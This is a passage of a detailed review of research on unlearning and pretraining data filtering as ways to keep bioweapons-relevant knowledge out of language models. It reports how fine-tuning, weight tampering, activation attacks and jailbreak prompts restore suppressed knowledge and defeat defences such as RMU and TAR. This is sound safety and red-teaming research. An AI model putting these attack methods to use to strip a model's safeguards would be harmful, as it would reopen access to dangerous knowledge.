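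Removing the noise therefore doesn't fully reverse the unlearning. When asked about drug resistance in influenza, a repaired model replied fluently that no relevant mutation was known, whereas the original model had correctly named one. RMU changes what certain neurons output but not what activates them. One possible explanation is that some of these neurons once contributed something useful on these subjects and now contribute noise, and blocking the noise doesn't restore their old function. Early experiments to test this were inconclusive.

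Łucki and colleagues recovered more accuracy by removing a different direction at each layer. This raised the RMU model's score to 64.7%, slightly above the original model's, so on multiple-choice biology questions a thorough enough repair leaves little sign of the deeper part of the unlearning. The same treatment recovered only under half of the accuracy that NPO had removed. Most of the evidence that unlearning is shallow comes from RMU and similar methods that also scramble activations, and it applies less strongly to methods that train against the answers themselves.

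### Training on some facts to recover others

Fine-tuning tests also have weaknesses. If a model regains knowledge of a subject after 50 training steps, we can't tell whether 50 is few or many without knowing how many steps a model that never knew the subject would need. If the training text contains the answers, the model may have relearned them from that text.

Deeb and Roger designed their test to avoid both difficulties. They collected independent facts, so that knowing some would not help a model guess the rest. One set paired twentieth-century events with their years, another was WMDP without its overlapping questions, and a third drew on separate subject areas of MMLU. They unlearned all the facts in a set from Llama 3 8B, split the set into five parts of 157 questions, retrained the model on four parts and tested it on the fifth. Retraining could not teach the model the facts in the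 fifth part, so if its accuracy on them recovered, unlearning had suppressed those facts rather than removed them.

They measured success by the recovery rate, which is the retrained model's accuracy on the fifth part divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. They tried three methods: RMU, gradient difference (which trains a model to do worse on the forget set while doing well on the retain set) and training on wrong answers. The recovery rate on all the facts the model had learned in pretraining was at least 88% for every method.

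The 88% recovery rate slightly overstates the attack's success, because a model can get some answers right by guessing. If the original model scored 70% on four-option questions, a model that knew nothing would still score about 25%, for a recovery rate of 36%. A recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 61.6%, which is still about four-fifths of the way from guessing to the original score, so most of the knowledge survived by either measure.

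Unlearning methods can badly damage a model without erasing the knowledge they target, so the need to protect the model's other abilities does not fully explain their failures. Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU until the model's accuracy on what it was supposed to keep had fallen to 25%, and retraining still brought back most of the facts about dates. The knowledge often returned even when there was no penalty for collateral damage.

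One experiment did show removal, or something close to it. The researchers invented people with random birthdays, taught these to the model by fine-tuning, and then unlearned them. Recovery rates fell below 35% for gradient difference and training on wrong answers, but stayed high for RMU. Facts that a model learns late in training may be stored less deeply and be easier to remove. The result comes from a single artificial dataset, but it is a reason to distrust tests that teach a model made-up facts and then measure how well a method deletes them, since weapons-relevant knowledge comes from pretraining.

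Deeb and Roger describe the test's limits. If a method hid each fact separately in a different part of the model, retraining on some would not uncover the others, so passing the test doesn't prove removal. They partly addressed this by building a model that hid certain birthdays while still giving others. Unlearning had cut its accuracy on the hidden ones from 98% to 35%, and retraining quickly raised it to 83%. The test also suits facts better than skills, because an ability such as writing malicious code would be hard to divide into independent pieces.

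### Making unlearning survive fine-tuning

If an attacker can undo unlearning by further training, a developer can try to train the model in advance to resist it. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) took this approach with TAR (tampering attack resistance) in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. Several of them, including Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, had also worked on WMDP.

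TAR starts with a model that has already gone through ordinary unlearning. At each step of TAR training, the procedure makes a temporary copy of the model, attacks the copy with up to 64 steps of fine-tuning, and measures how much hazardous ability the attack brought back. It then adjusts the real model so that the same attack would achieve less next time. The goal is to minimise

$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\cdot\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\left[L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\right] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\cdot L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

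Here $\text{attack}(\theta)$ denotes the weights after a simulated attack, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over different kinds of attack. $L_{\text{TR}}$ is high when the attack has worked. $L_{\text{retain}}$ grows as the model gets worse at ordinary text, and the two $\lambda$s set how much each term counts.

The choice of $L_{\text{TR}}$ mattered a great deal. Tamirisa and colleagues trained the model to remain uncertain after an attack, spreading probability evenly over possible next words, and it did so throughout the simulated attacks. When models were instead trained to maximize the attacker's prediction error, an obvious alternative, the error spiked in the first few steps and then fell, and the attack continued as usual.

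Tamirisa and colleagues then ran up to 26 different fine-tuning attacks on Llama-3-8B models, most of them 500 steps long. Averaged over the attacks, an RMU model's biology score rose from 31.2% to 64.9%, not far below the undefended model's 70.5%, while the TAR model's score rose from 28.1% to 35.2%. The TAR model's chemistry score did not rise, and its cybersecurity score rose by five points. TAR lowered general knowledge scores on MMLU by about 10.6 points, averaged over the three subjects, compared with one or two points for RMU. They also reported that TAR was less reliable against some lightweight forms of fine-tuning, which train a small add-on instead of the whole model.

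Qi and colleagues, at Princeton and Google, retested the published biology model. They reran three of the developers' own 1,000-step attacks, changing only the random seed, which affects such things as the order of the training examples. The developers had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and the third reached about 45%. Over five repeats, the best run of each attack exceeded 60%. The best run matters most because an attacker can try repeatedly.

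They also fine-tuned the model on biology text that contained none of the material TAR was meant to remove, and most of the lost score came back. They found that some attacks had failed because the model's error rose sharply in the first few steps of fine-tuning and disrupted the rest. Keeping those steps stable made attacks succeed consistently, so TAR was still partly vulnerable to the fine-tuning it was designed to resist.

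Averaging over many attacks had hidden part of this. Qi and colleagues counted 28 attacks in the version of the paper they examined, and 20 were variations on fine-tuning with the same collection of biology text. Only two used the lightweight method, and both broke the safeguard. That version claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 steps, but the later version, which cites their retest, refers to hundreds.

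The model was also damaged more than its MMLU score reflected. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the corrected TAR model scored 4.8%, against 74.4% for the original. On one of the refusal tests, it complied with 32.2% of harmful requests, up from 22.2%, possibly because the new training had weakened its earlier safety training.

### What the tests of 2025 and 2026 found

The broadest comparison is *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025). The team, which included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, targeting WMDP biology, and attacked the resulting models in eleven ways. Five attacks changed only the prompt, and the other six tampered with the model's weights or activations.

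The table gives biology scores, in percent, after unlearning, after the most successful prompt attack, and after the most successful tampering attack. The last column gives the MT-Bench conversation score, out of 10, before any attack.

| Method | Unlearned | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70 | 75 | 71 | 7.8 |
| Gradient difference | 25 | 27 | 67 | 1.3 |
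| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 6.8 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32 | 39 | 64 | 7.1 |
| RepNoise | 29 | 30 | 65 | 7.1 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 | 7.6 |
| Circuit breaking | 26 | 28 | 66 | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 1.2 |
| PB&J | 31 | 32 | 64 | 7.8 |

Tampering raised the scores of seven of the eight methods by between 31 and 47 points, and Che and colleagues found that 16 or fewer steps of fine-tuning could undo state-of-the-art unlearning. Latent adversarial training, which is meant to make a model more robust by disturbing its internal activations during training, made no visible difference. Under the best tampering attack, RMU's score rose 31 points without this training and 32 with it.

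TAR was the exception, at 36%. But its MT-Bench score was only 1.2, which means the model could scarcely write a sentence and was of little use to anyone. The two independent tests of TAR are reasonably consistent. It withstood the short attacks that defeated every other method, but failed under repeated attacks of 1,000 steps.

Work published in 2026 has not reversed this verdict for methods that edit a finished model, though distillation, which here means training a fresh model on an unlearned one's outputs, may be an exception. *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit whose developers ran nine tampering attacks on 21 open-weight models, describes a "crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation" in the field, because research groups choose different attacks and measures of success. That makes it hard to compare claims for new methods with those for old ones. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight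 LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested TAR and a newer defence called SEAM as protections for refusals. They found that simple attacks without fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful answers from mostly under 10% to between 16% and 96%. Those versions were not designed to remove knowledge, so the result is only indirect evidence about unlearning, but it shows that a defence built to stop one kind of attack may do little against another.

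### Closed models

Nearly all of these attacks need the model's weights. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), which offers tools for measuring what open-weight models can do without their safeguards, notes that users of a closed model can't reach its weights or internal states. RMU's designers proposed it for closed models, and Łucki and colleagues acknowledged that they had attacked it under conditions its designers never claimed it would survive.

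Che and colleagues' figures support that use. The best prompt attack raised the model's score by two points or less for five of their eight methods. Even with the worst method, ELM, the score reached only 38%, compared with 70% for the original model. Knowledge left in the weights does no harm if attackers can't reach it. Deeb and Roger agree that safety doesn't strictly require full removal, but they argue for aiming at it because the weaker property, that attackers can't reach the knowledge, is hard to verify.

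Qi and colleagues compare the situation to rating safes. A TL-15 rating means only that a safe can withstand an expert using a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. Unlearning in closed models could carry a similar label, such as "resists ordinary prompting and known automated jailbreaks".

Deeb and Roger cite work, led by Nathaniel Li, in which people jailbroke RMU with hand-written attacks, although it had resisted many automated ones. Li had also led the WMDP paper. Łucki and colleagues found adversarial text that also works through the prompt alone, but they needed the weights to find it and did not show that an outsider could find such text for a closed model. The text raised RMU's score to 53.9% and the refusal-trained model's to 49.0%, so unlearning was no better against this attack than refusal training on the same subject. Weights can also leak, and some companies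 let customers fine-tune the models they serve. Li and colleagues proposed unlearning after customers fine-tune a model. A company that allowed fine-tuning after unlearning would let customers use fine-tuning to attack the unlearning, which is the attack that works best.

For a developer of closed models, partial suppression is probably useful as an extra layer of protection, provided that it doesn't remove too much legitimate biology. The developer can investigate how useful it is better than anyone else. Che and colleagues found that a model's resistance to a small amount of fine-tuning predicted its resistance to prompt attacks, and that fine-tuning generally recovered more than the best prompts did. A company can therefore fine-tune its own model in private to get a cautious estimate of what some future jailbreak might bring out. Testing with prompts alone gives only a minimum for that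 estimate.

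## How well does filtering work in outside experiments?

Since unlearning mostly failed to remove knowledge learned in pretraining, O'Brien and colleagues tried leaving it out from the start. They removed dual-use biology from a large body of text, trained language models from scratch on the rest, and then attacked them to see how easily the models could acquire the missing knowledge. They also trained an otherwise identical model on the unfiltered text to measure the filter's effect.

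### How the filter works

O'Brien and colleagues took their filter's examples of what to remove from the WMDP project, whose forget set for biology contains 24,453 scientific papers. They used 66,360 of the project's papers on general biology as examples of what to keep.

The filter's first stage is a blocklist, a list of words and phrases that suggest a document is about the target subject. To build it, the team gave Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, 15,231 of the forget papers and asked it for technical terms that rarely appear in ordinary writing. They held back the other papers for tuning and testing. They then dropped terms that the model rated as not relevant to biological risk on their own, along with terms that were too common in general biology papers. This left 6,178 terms, ranging from narrow ones such as "filoviruses", the family that includes Ebola, to broad ones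 such as "bioinformatics".

A document with fewer than two of these terms stays in the training data without further checks. In the main corpus, 91.58% of documents passed this way. Looking up words needs only ordinary processors, so screening 410 million documents is practical.

Documents with two or more terms can go on to a second stage, a classifier that considers the whole text. The team used ModernBERT-Large, a small language model suited to sorting text, and fine-tuned it on 198,184 labelled documents. Most of the expert-labelled examples were scientific papers, but the same facts could appear online in other forms, so the team had a Llama model rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles. They also added web pages that Llama 3.3 70B had labelled. The classifier estimates the probability that each passage contains the unwanted knowledge, and the filter removes a document if any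 passage scores above the low threshold of 0.0105.

O'Brien and colleagues tested two main filters, one strong and one weak. The strong filter skips the classifier and removes every document with two or more blocklist terms. It removed 8.42% of documents (about 34.5 million) in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% in annealing, a shorter final stage with more scientific papers, encyclopedia articles, and question-and-answer data. The weak filter works the same way in the main stage but also uses the classifier in annealing, which cut the share removed there to 4.96%. The two models' training data therefore differs only in the last 50 billion of 550 billion tokens.

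Filtering out mostly scientific text would leave a model with less to train on, and less science in particular. For the weak filter's annealing stage, the team replaced the removed text with documents that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had approved. Every filtered model trained on the same number of tokens as the unfiltered one, so it went through the remaining text slightly more than once.

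Filtering took very little computation compared with training. The most demanding version, which used the classifier in both stages, added 0.83%, and the weak filter added 0.61%. About two-thirds of the 0.83% went to generating labels and example texts with Llama models. That work doesn't depend on the size of the model being trained, so filtering would probably add a smaller percentage for a larger model.

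### What the filter gets wrong

The filter removes a lot of harmless text. In a test on held-out papers, the blocklist caught 98% of the forget papers, but only 58% of the documents it flagged were forget papers. When the team added web pages to the test, that share fell to 44%.

The classifier improves on this but still makes odd mistakes. A small random sample of the documents that the weak filter removed includes a Wikipedia article on a college basketball tournament cancelled because of COVID-19, a news report about oil prices during the Omicron wave, and a programmers' discussion of how to protect software from reverse engineering. It also includes medical research with obvious legitimate uses, such as a study of hepatitis B patients.

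It is harder to tell how much unwanted text got past the filter. The 98% figure applies to scientific papers of the kind the team used to build the blocklist. The web pages in the test don't help much, because the blocklist had already flagged them, so the test could not reveal pages it had missed. O'Brien and colleagues did not measure the filter's accuracy on the training data, since labelling enough of it would have been very difficult. They inferred from the models' low scores that the filter had caught enough.

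They also trained a model with a much less aggressive filter, which removed a document only if the classifier gave it a probability above 0.5. This filter removed 0.94% of documents in the main stage and 2.02% in annealing. The paper's comparison of filter settings leaves out this model, though its results would matter to a developer worried about losing good data. The comparison does cover versions that used the classifier in the main stage at the original low threshold, and these reduced the unwanted knowledge about as well as the blocklist alone.

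### Models trained to be compared

Each model has 6.9 billion parameters (weights). The main stage of pretraining used 500 billion tokens from DCLM, a collection of English web pages already selected for quality. Half of the annealing text also came from DCLM, and the rest was mostly academic papers, Wikipedia and instruction-following examples. The team included more science than usual so that the unfiltered model would know enough biology for any loss of that knowledge to be noticeable.

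One training run took about five days on 128 Nvidia H100 chips, and all of the project's pretraining ran under a $476,000 computing contract. With that budget, O'Brien and colleagues could afford to train several models only if each was modest. They trained the unfiltered model until it passed 50% on WMDP's biology questions and spent the remaining money on filtered versions. They didn't turn the models into chat assistants, so the tests cover little beyond question-answering.

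### Right answers without the knowledge

A model can score well above chance on WMDP without knowing the biology. Always choosing the longest of the four answers would score 46%, compared with 25% expected from guessing. For example, one question asks what a particular enzyme does in influenza viruses. The correct answer is the longest and most detailed of the four, and it reads like a textbook definition.

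To see how much such clues matter, O'Brien and colleagues gave three open-weight models the four answers to each question but not the question itself. Llama 3.3 70B chose correctly 54.7% of the time, Llama 4 Scout 51.4% and OLMo 2 32B 50.1%. Llama 3.3 couldn't have memorised the benchmark, because its training data reportedly ended in December 2023, three months before WMDP came out. All three models were right on 405 of the 1,273 questions. If they had guessed at random, all three would have been right on about 20.

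A capable model that knew none of the biology might therefore still score close to 50% on the full benchmark. When unlearning lowers a model's score to about 25%, it has probably also damaged the model's ability to use the clues, as one would expect from a method that scrambles activations.

The team made two smaller tests to correct for the problem. The first, the robust subset, leaves out the 405 questions that all three models had answered blind and keeps the other 868. The second is a fill-in test, known in the field as a cloze test, in which the model never sees the four options together. The researchers give it the question, calculate how likely the model is to continue with each answer, and count the likeliest as its choice. They score an answer $a$ of $n$ tokens as

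$$\text{score}(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(a_i \mid q, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1})$$

where $q$ is the question, $a_i$ is the answer's $i$-th token, and $p$ is the probability that the model gives that token after the question and the earlier part of the answer. Dividing by $n$ keeps long answers from losing just because they have more tokens. Suppose one answer has two tokens with probabilities 0.2 and 0.3, and another has four tokens with a probability of 0.4 each. The logarithms add up to about −2.8 for the first and −3.7 for the second, so the short answer would win on the total. The averages are −1.4 and −0.9, so the long answer wins, as it should, because the model found each of its words more likely.

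The team used OpenAI's o3 to find questions that make no sense without their answer options, such as those asking "which of the following". They dropped these 197 questions, leaving 1,076 for the fill-in test. Guessing still scores 25% on both tests.

### What the filtered models knew

The table shows the scores, in percent, of the unfiltered model and the two filtered ones. PIQA tests common sense about physical objects, LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, and HellaSwag tests whether it can pick the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene.

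| Test | Unfiltered | Weak filter | Strong filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, all questions | 52.8 | 41.2 | 39.9 |
| WMDP biology, the 405 shortcut questions | 73.3 | 56.8 | 49.1 |
| WMDP biology, robust subset | 43.2 | 33.9 | 34.7 |
| WMDP biology, fill-in test | 36.3 | 26.8 | 24.4 |
| MMLU | 44.9 | 44.8 | 43.2 |
| PIQA | 76.4 | 76.9 | 75.7 |
| LAMBADA | 47.1 | 54.1 | 47.3 |
| HellaSwag | 55.8 | 55.8 | 55.9 |

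On the fill-in test, both filters brought the model to about the level of guessing. On the robust subset, the unfiltered model scored 18.2 points above chance, and the weakly filtered model scored 8.9 points above. The filtered models may have kept some of the targeted biology, or they may have used clues too subtle for the robust subset to exclude. O'Brien and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, but the results do not settle the question.

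A filter could also lower a model's score by discarding so many multiple-choice biology exams that the format becomes unfamiliar. To test this, the researchers gave the unfiltered and weakly filtered models extra training on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents, after removing any that the blocklist flagged. Both models improved by about two points on the robust subset. The gap between them hardly changed, so unfamiliarity with the format doesn't explain it.

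Filtering barely changed the general scores, apart from a seven-point gain on LAMBADA with the weak filter. That gain is probably not meaningful, since the unfiltered model scores 47.1% on LAMBADA in one of the paper's tables and 51.9% in another. The strong filter lowered MMLU by 1.7 points, and O'Brien and colleagues cite this small loss in their summary post when they call the weak filter the best compromise. They were surprised that discarding nearly a tenth of the training documents did so little harm, and they concluded that developers should worry more about filtering too little than too much.

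That conclusion is less certain for the subjects closest to the filtered material. The team tested harmless biology with MMLU's high-school and college biology questions, but left out virology and medical genetics because they overlap with WMDP. RMU had done the most damage in virology. The study gives no separate virology score for the filtered models, so a medical school or vaccine company could not tell from it how much virology knowledge the models had lost.

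### Comparison with circuit breaking

For comparison, the team applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model, because Che and colleagues had found it among the methods most resistant to tampering. They also made a second version that added latent adversarial training. They decided against TAR, which takes a lot of computing power and had badly damaged models in earlier tests.

Before any tampering, filtering and circuit breaking were about equally effective. In O'Brien and colleagues' charts, which don't give exact figures for the circuit-broken models, circuit breaking did slightly better on the robust multiple-choice questions and filtering did slightly better on the fill-in test. Neither harmed general ability much. Circuit breaking was also better when the attacker put 16 solved questions in the prompt, while filtering was better on average against an automated search for adversarial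 text.

Filtering is clearly better only when the attacker can change the weights, so these results give a developer who plans to keep the weights private little reason to prefer it. Circuit breaking works on a finished model, and adding or adjusting it takes far less work than repeating a pretraining run.

### Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning

In the main attack, the researchers fine-tuned each model on the forget papers for two full passes, or about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. They ran the attack four times on each model, twice changing all the weights and twice training only a small add-on. The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, which is within reach of many university groups and some individuals.

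The circuit-broken models returned to the unfiltered model's level after a small amount of this training. The filtered models improved too, but after 10,000 steps they still scored noticeably lower than the unfiltered model. In their summary post, O'Brien and colleagues count a model as tamper-resistant if its score stays below the unfiltered baseline after the attack, so a model can qualify even if it learned something from the attack. The team did not expect filtering to survive unlimited training on good data.

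The attack was hard to resist on WMDP because the forget set includes the papers that experts used to write the benchmark's questions. For the version of the study published at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, O'Brien and colleagues also ran the attack with the 80,000 removed annealing documents that the classifier had rated most likely to contain the unwanted knowledge. With the same number of tokens, these documents restored less of the score than the papers did, especially on the fill-in test. The researchers expect that an attacker with everything the filter removed would do better than one with only these documents.

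Filtering worked best against fine-tuning on harmless text. After a similar amount of training on Wikipedia text, the filtered models' biology scores had not changed, while the circuit-broken models quickly regained theirs. Unlearning was undone in a similar way, when fine-tuning on a few harmless examples restored most of what RMU had suppressed. Companies often fine-tune open models on their own documents, so they would often accidentally remove a safeguard that can't withstand harmless training.

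O'Brien and colleagues describe filtering as more than ten times as resistant to tampering as the post-training defences. Earlier work had undone those defences within several hundred steps, and the filtered models were still behind after 10,000. But steps vary in size, from a few examples to more than a hundred. Qi and colleagues had attacked TAR with up to 1,000 steps of as many as 64 examples each, or at most 64,000 examples, counting repeats. The attack on the filtered models used 16 examples per step, or 160,000 in all, which is about two and a half times as many. It was still the most extensive of the published attacks that the team compared, and their own circuit-broken models failed early under the same attack.

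The researchers accept that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms. Anyone able to run 100 steps has the equipment and skill to run thousands more at little extra cost. They think good training data is the more serious obstacle, citing the WMDP project's cost of more than $200,000, and they suggest that truly hazardous material would be even harder to collect.

The $200,000 is a poor measure of that obstacle because most of it paid for experts to write and check questions, which an attacker doesn't need. The forget papers came from PubMed, a public database of biomedical research, and someone who could recognise the relevant papers could assemble a similar collection for much less. The second part of the argument is stronger, because some weapons-relevant knowledge is unpublished or scattered and a novice wouldn't know which papers matter. O'Brien and colleagues say that nobody yet understands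 well how the effort of building such a dataset relates to the damage it could do.

One attack, which adjusted the models' internal activations directly without changing any weights, worked better against filtering than against circuit breaking with latent adversarial training. Under this attack, the filtered models scored unexpectedly high on the multiple-choice questions. The attack failed on the fill-in test, and the team suspects that it had taught the models to exploit clues in the multiple-choice options.

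### When the prompt contains the answer

A filtered model can still read text in its prompt, which may supply the knowledge that filtering removed. To test how much this matters, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 abstracts from the forget papers. They asked for questions that an expert could answer from memory and that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract but easy with it. They then tested each model twice, first without the abstract (closed-book) and then with it in the prompt (open-book).

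The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstracts and nearly matched the unfiltered model when given them. In their summary post, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the best answers may draw on both the passage and what a model already knows. If so, a model that lacks the knowledge is at a modest disadvantage even when it is given the right text.

The experiment tests search under ideal conditions, since the model receives exactly the passage it needs. In real use, a model would have to find the right papers among many, notice where they conflict, and combine them. Filtering may interfere with those tasks more than with reading one abstract. The open-book scores show that a filtered model can still use information it is given, but not that a filtered model with a search engine would be as useful to an attacker as an unfiltered one.

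Circuit breaking did help here, because it disrupts the model's processing of a subject whether the facts came from the weights or the prompt. Filtered models with circuit breaking did not answer well even when they had the abstract. The combination also resisted solved examples in the prompt and direct changes to activations better than filtering alone. But fine-tuning removes circuit breaking. Once the attackers fine-tuned the models and then supplied the abstracts, every model the team tested answered well, including those with combined defences.

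This is a serious gap for an open-weight model, because whoever holds the weights can do both. For a closed model, O'Brien and colleagues see a possible advantage in it. A company could train one filtered model for everyone and give vetted scientists access to a database of the sensitive papers, which the model could read for them. That would be cheaper than the arrangement Li and colleagues proposed, with one model for the public and another for approved users, because the company would only have to control access to the database.

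### Teaching the model false biology

Training a model on falsehoods about a subject might make it resist learning that subject even more than leaving the subject out of its training data. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the forget papers in two ways. One version changed numbers, names and technical terms but would still look right to a non-expert. The other replaced the content with muddled high-school cell biology, so that a passage on anthrax described the bacterium as "a nuclear, cellular, acidic, mitochondrial virus". They mixed these documents into the annealing stage of models that already had the strong filter.

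The false documents made the models slightly slower to learn the real biology during fine-tuning, as measured by multiple-choice questions. On the other tests, the documents did not help and, unexpectedly, often raised the models' scores. The team guesses that text full of biological vocabulary made the models better at spotting clues in the questions. They also think that rewriting each paper separately produced inconsistent errors, so the models had no coherent false account to learn. Anthropic's alignment researchers had earlier changed a model's beliefs with synthetic documents, so the method may work with more careful design.

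### Why filtering works on facts and not on manners

Other researchers had already filtered harmful text from training data, with less encouraging results. Maini and colleagues (2025) filtered out toxic and harmful text, then gave their models ordinary safety training. Some of the filtered models were easier to jailbreak than unfiltered ones, and a second group found much the same. Both groups suspected that a model needs some knowledge of harmful behaviour to avoid it.

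O'Brien and colleagues ran their own attacks on two of Maini and colleagues' 1.7-billion-parameter models. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning than the unfiltered one, but considerably more vulnerable to prompts containing examples of compliance with harmful requests.

They propose that the difference comes from what the filter is meant to prevent. Insulting someone or agreeing to a harmful request takes no precise information, and a model can learn to do either from almost any text. The details of how a virus infects cells come from a small number of documents, and a model can't easily work them out without training on those documents. This would explain both sets of results, and it suggests filtering suits weapons-relevant knowledge better than most other harms. The evidence for this explanation is limited because the experiments on toxicity and biology used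 different models, filters and tests.

The study tested only biology, but the same reasoning suggests that filtering would work less well in cybersecurity, where attackers rely on general programming skill as much as on particular facts.

### How far the results extend

The models are small and weak by current standards. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open-weight model of similar size with far more training, scored 64.6% on the robust subset and 46.3% on the fill-in test, while the study's unfiltered model scored 43.2% and 36.3%. The filter therefore had relatively little knowledge to keep the models from learning. A larger model might work out some missing facts from the biology that remains, learn them faster during an attack, or learn more from the few relevant documents that get past a filter. O'Brien and colleagues ask for experiments at several model sizes so that developers can see the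 trend.

The experiment's reliance on WMDP also limits what it shows. The blocklist and the fine-tuning attack both used the forget papers, and the test questions came from some of the same papers. The filter therefore targeted the subjects on the test, so the results are weaker evidence about hazardous knowledge that WMDP doesn't cover. A developer would also have to decide for itself what to filter out.

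The attacks may also have been too weak. The researchers say they did their best to tune them, but that other attacks would probably extract more. The attackers were co-authors of the study that proposed the defence, so tests by others would be valuable. O'Brien and colleagues published their models, including versions saved partway through training, and invited others to attack them.

The closest thing to independent confirmation that they cite is a study by Lee and colleagues (2025), done at about the same time. Lee and colleagues trained small models, of up to 500 million parameters, to imitate another model on filtered data, and also found that the missing abilities were hard to restore. Their study is not a replication, because it used a different method on models less than a tenth of the size, and its fine-tuning attacks ran for at most 500 steps. A full replication would mean pretraining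 several models again, which few academic groups can afford. Anthropic and OpenAI can afford it, and both have filtered their own training data.

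## What happened when Anthropic and OpenAI filtered their own training data?

In August 2025, the same month O'Brien and colleagues released their preprint, Anthropic and OpenAI each published results from models trained on filtered data. Neither company reported an effect as large as the outside researchers had. But the three groups removed different material and measured outcomes differently, so the company results are not failed replications.

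### Anthropic's classifiers

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, tried to keep information about CBRN weapons out of Anthropic's pretraining data. They chose this stage partly because unlearning had proved unreliable, citing both Deeb and Roger, and Łucki and colleagues.

Their filter scores every document in the corpus for harmfulness and removes those above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold removes more of the dangerous text but also more of the harmless science.

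The team compared six ways of producing the score. The one that needs the least compute measures how densely names from a list of sensitive CBRN terms appear in a document. FastText, a simple program, judges a document by its words and pairs of neighbouring words. Two more methods use a "canary" model that the team exposed to harmful CBRN text, either by fine-tuning it or by putting examples in its prompt. Language models predict familiar material more easily, so if the canary predicts a document much better than an ordinary model does, the document probably contains similar material.

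The remaining two methods use a constitution, Anthropic's term for a written description of harmful and harmless content. In one, the researchers gave the constitution to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large and expensive model, and asked it to flag documents that broke the rules. In the other, they fine-tuned a much smaller model on examples labelled harmful or harmless. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company uses classifiers of the second type to screen conversations with its deployed models.

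To rank the methods, the team needed documents that they already knew to be harmful or harmless. They had none, so they asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write some. For harmless documents they used its answers to MMLU's chemistry and biology questions. For harmful ones they used answers to WMDP questions from a version of the model that doesn't refuse. They then gave the methods F1 scores, leaving out the list of names because it was meant to catch only some kinds of harm. F1 combines precision $P$ (the share of flagged documents that really are harmful) with recall $R$ (the share of harmful documents that the method flags):

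$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the constitution had an F1 score of 0.96, where 1 is perfect, and the small fine-tuned classifier scored 0.94. The blocklist that O'Brien and colleagues built had a recall of 98% and a precision of 58% on scientific papers, which gives an F1 score of about 0.73. Anthropic's test was probably easier, since one AI model had written all the documents.

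The team used the small classifier because running Sonnet over an entire pretraining corpus would have cost too much. They read samples of the documents it flagged and judged that these did contain the CBRN information they wanted to remove. They also tried combining the classifier with the list of names, and with Sonnet as a second step, and pretrained models on the output of each filter.

The list of names brought no consistent improvement, perhaps because the small classifier was already catching most documents that contained them. Adding Sonnet made the results worse, even though it had ranked first on the synthetic documents. Models trained on that data scored slightly higher on CBRN questions than models trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suggest that real pretraining text differs too much from the documents Claude had written. They also suspect that labelled examples convey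 the line between harmful and harmless science better than written instructions do. These results are a reason to be wary when a developer cites its classifier's accuracy as evidence that filtering worked.

### A cut of one third, or three questions in a hundred

To measure the filter's effect, the researchers pretrained pairs of models from scratch, one on unfiltered data and the other on filtered data. They drew the filtered set from a larger pool so that both models saw the same number of examples.

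They tested harmful knowledge with multiple-choice questions from WMDP. For harmless abilities, they focused on MMLU's chemistry and biology questions, because an overly aggressive filter would damage those first. They also tested mathematics, prose, code and all of MMLU.

The filtered model scored 30.8% on WMDP and the unfiltered model 33.7%. Because guessing earns 25%, Anthropic compared the two margins above chance:

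$$\frac{30.8 - 25}{33.7 - 25} = \frac{5.8}{8.7} \approx 0.67$$

The unfiltered model answered about 34 out of a hundred questions correctly and the filtered model about 31, a drop of 2.9 percentage points. A model guessing at random would have got 25. In its summary, Anthropic describes the drop as a 33% reduction because the filtered model lost about a third of the unfiltered model's margin over random guessing.

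A rough way to turn such scores into knowledge is to suppose that a model either knows an answer or picks one of the four options at random. If it knows a share $k$ of the answers, its score $a$ is

$$a = k + \frac{1-k}{4}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad k = \frac{a - 0.25}{0.75}$$

By this measure, the unfiltered model could answer 11.6% of the questions and the filtered model 7.7%, a drop of about four percentage points.

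Each score has a margin of error of 0.4 points. The fall is several times larger than that, so the filter very probably removed some knowledge. The 33% cut is less certain because it is a ratio of two small numbers. If both scores were off by 0.4 points in opposite directions, the true cut could be as small as 25% or as large as 41%. The researchers also tried several thresholds and chose which one to use for the headline figure, so it may be slightly overstated.

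The more serious problem is that Anthropic's unfiltered model had little weapons-relevant knowledge. It scored well below 46% on WMDP's biology questions, the score earned by always choosing the longest answer. On the same questions, Zephyr-7B scored 63.7% before unlearning, and the unfiltered model that O'Brien and colleagues trained scored 52.8%.

The test format may explain part of this. Anthropic's researchers don't say which WMDP questions they used, or whether the model saw all four options together. O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model scored 36.3% on the fill-in test, which hides the options and the clues they contain. That is close to Anthropic's 33.7%. Whatever the explanation, a filter can't take much away from a model that scores only 8.7 points above chance. A model as capable as the ones Anthropic sells would have learned more from the same corpus, including from whatever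 got past the filter, and the experiment can't show how such a model would have done.

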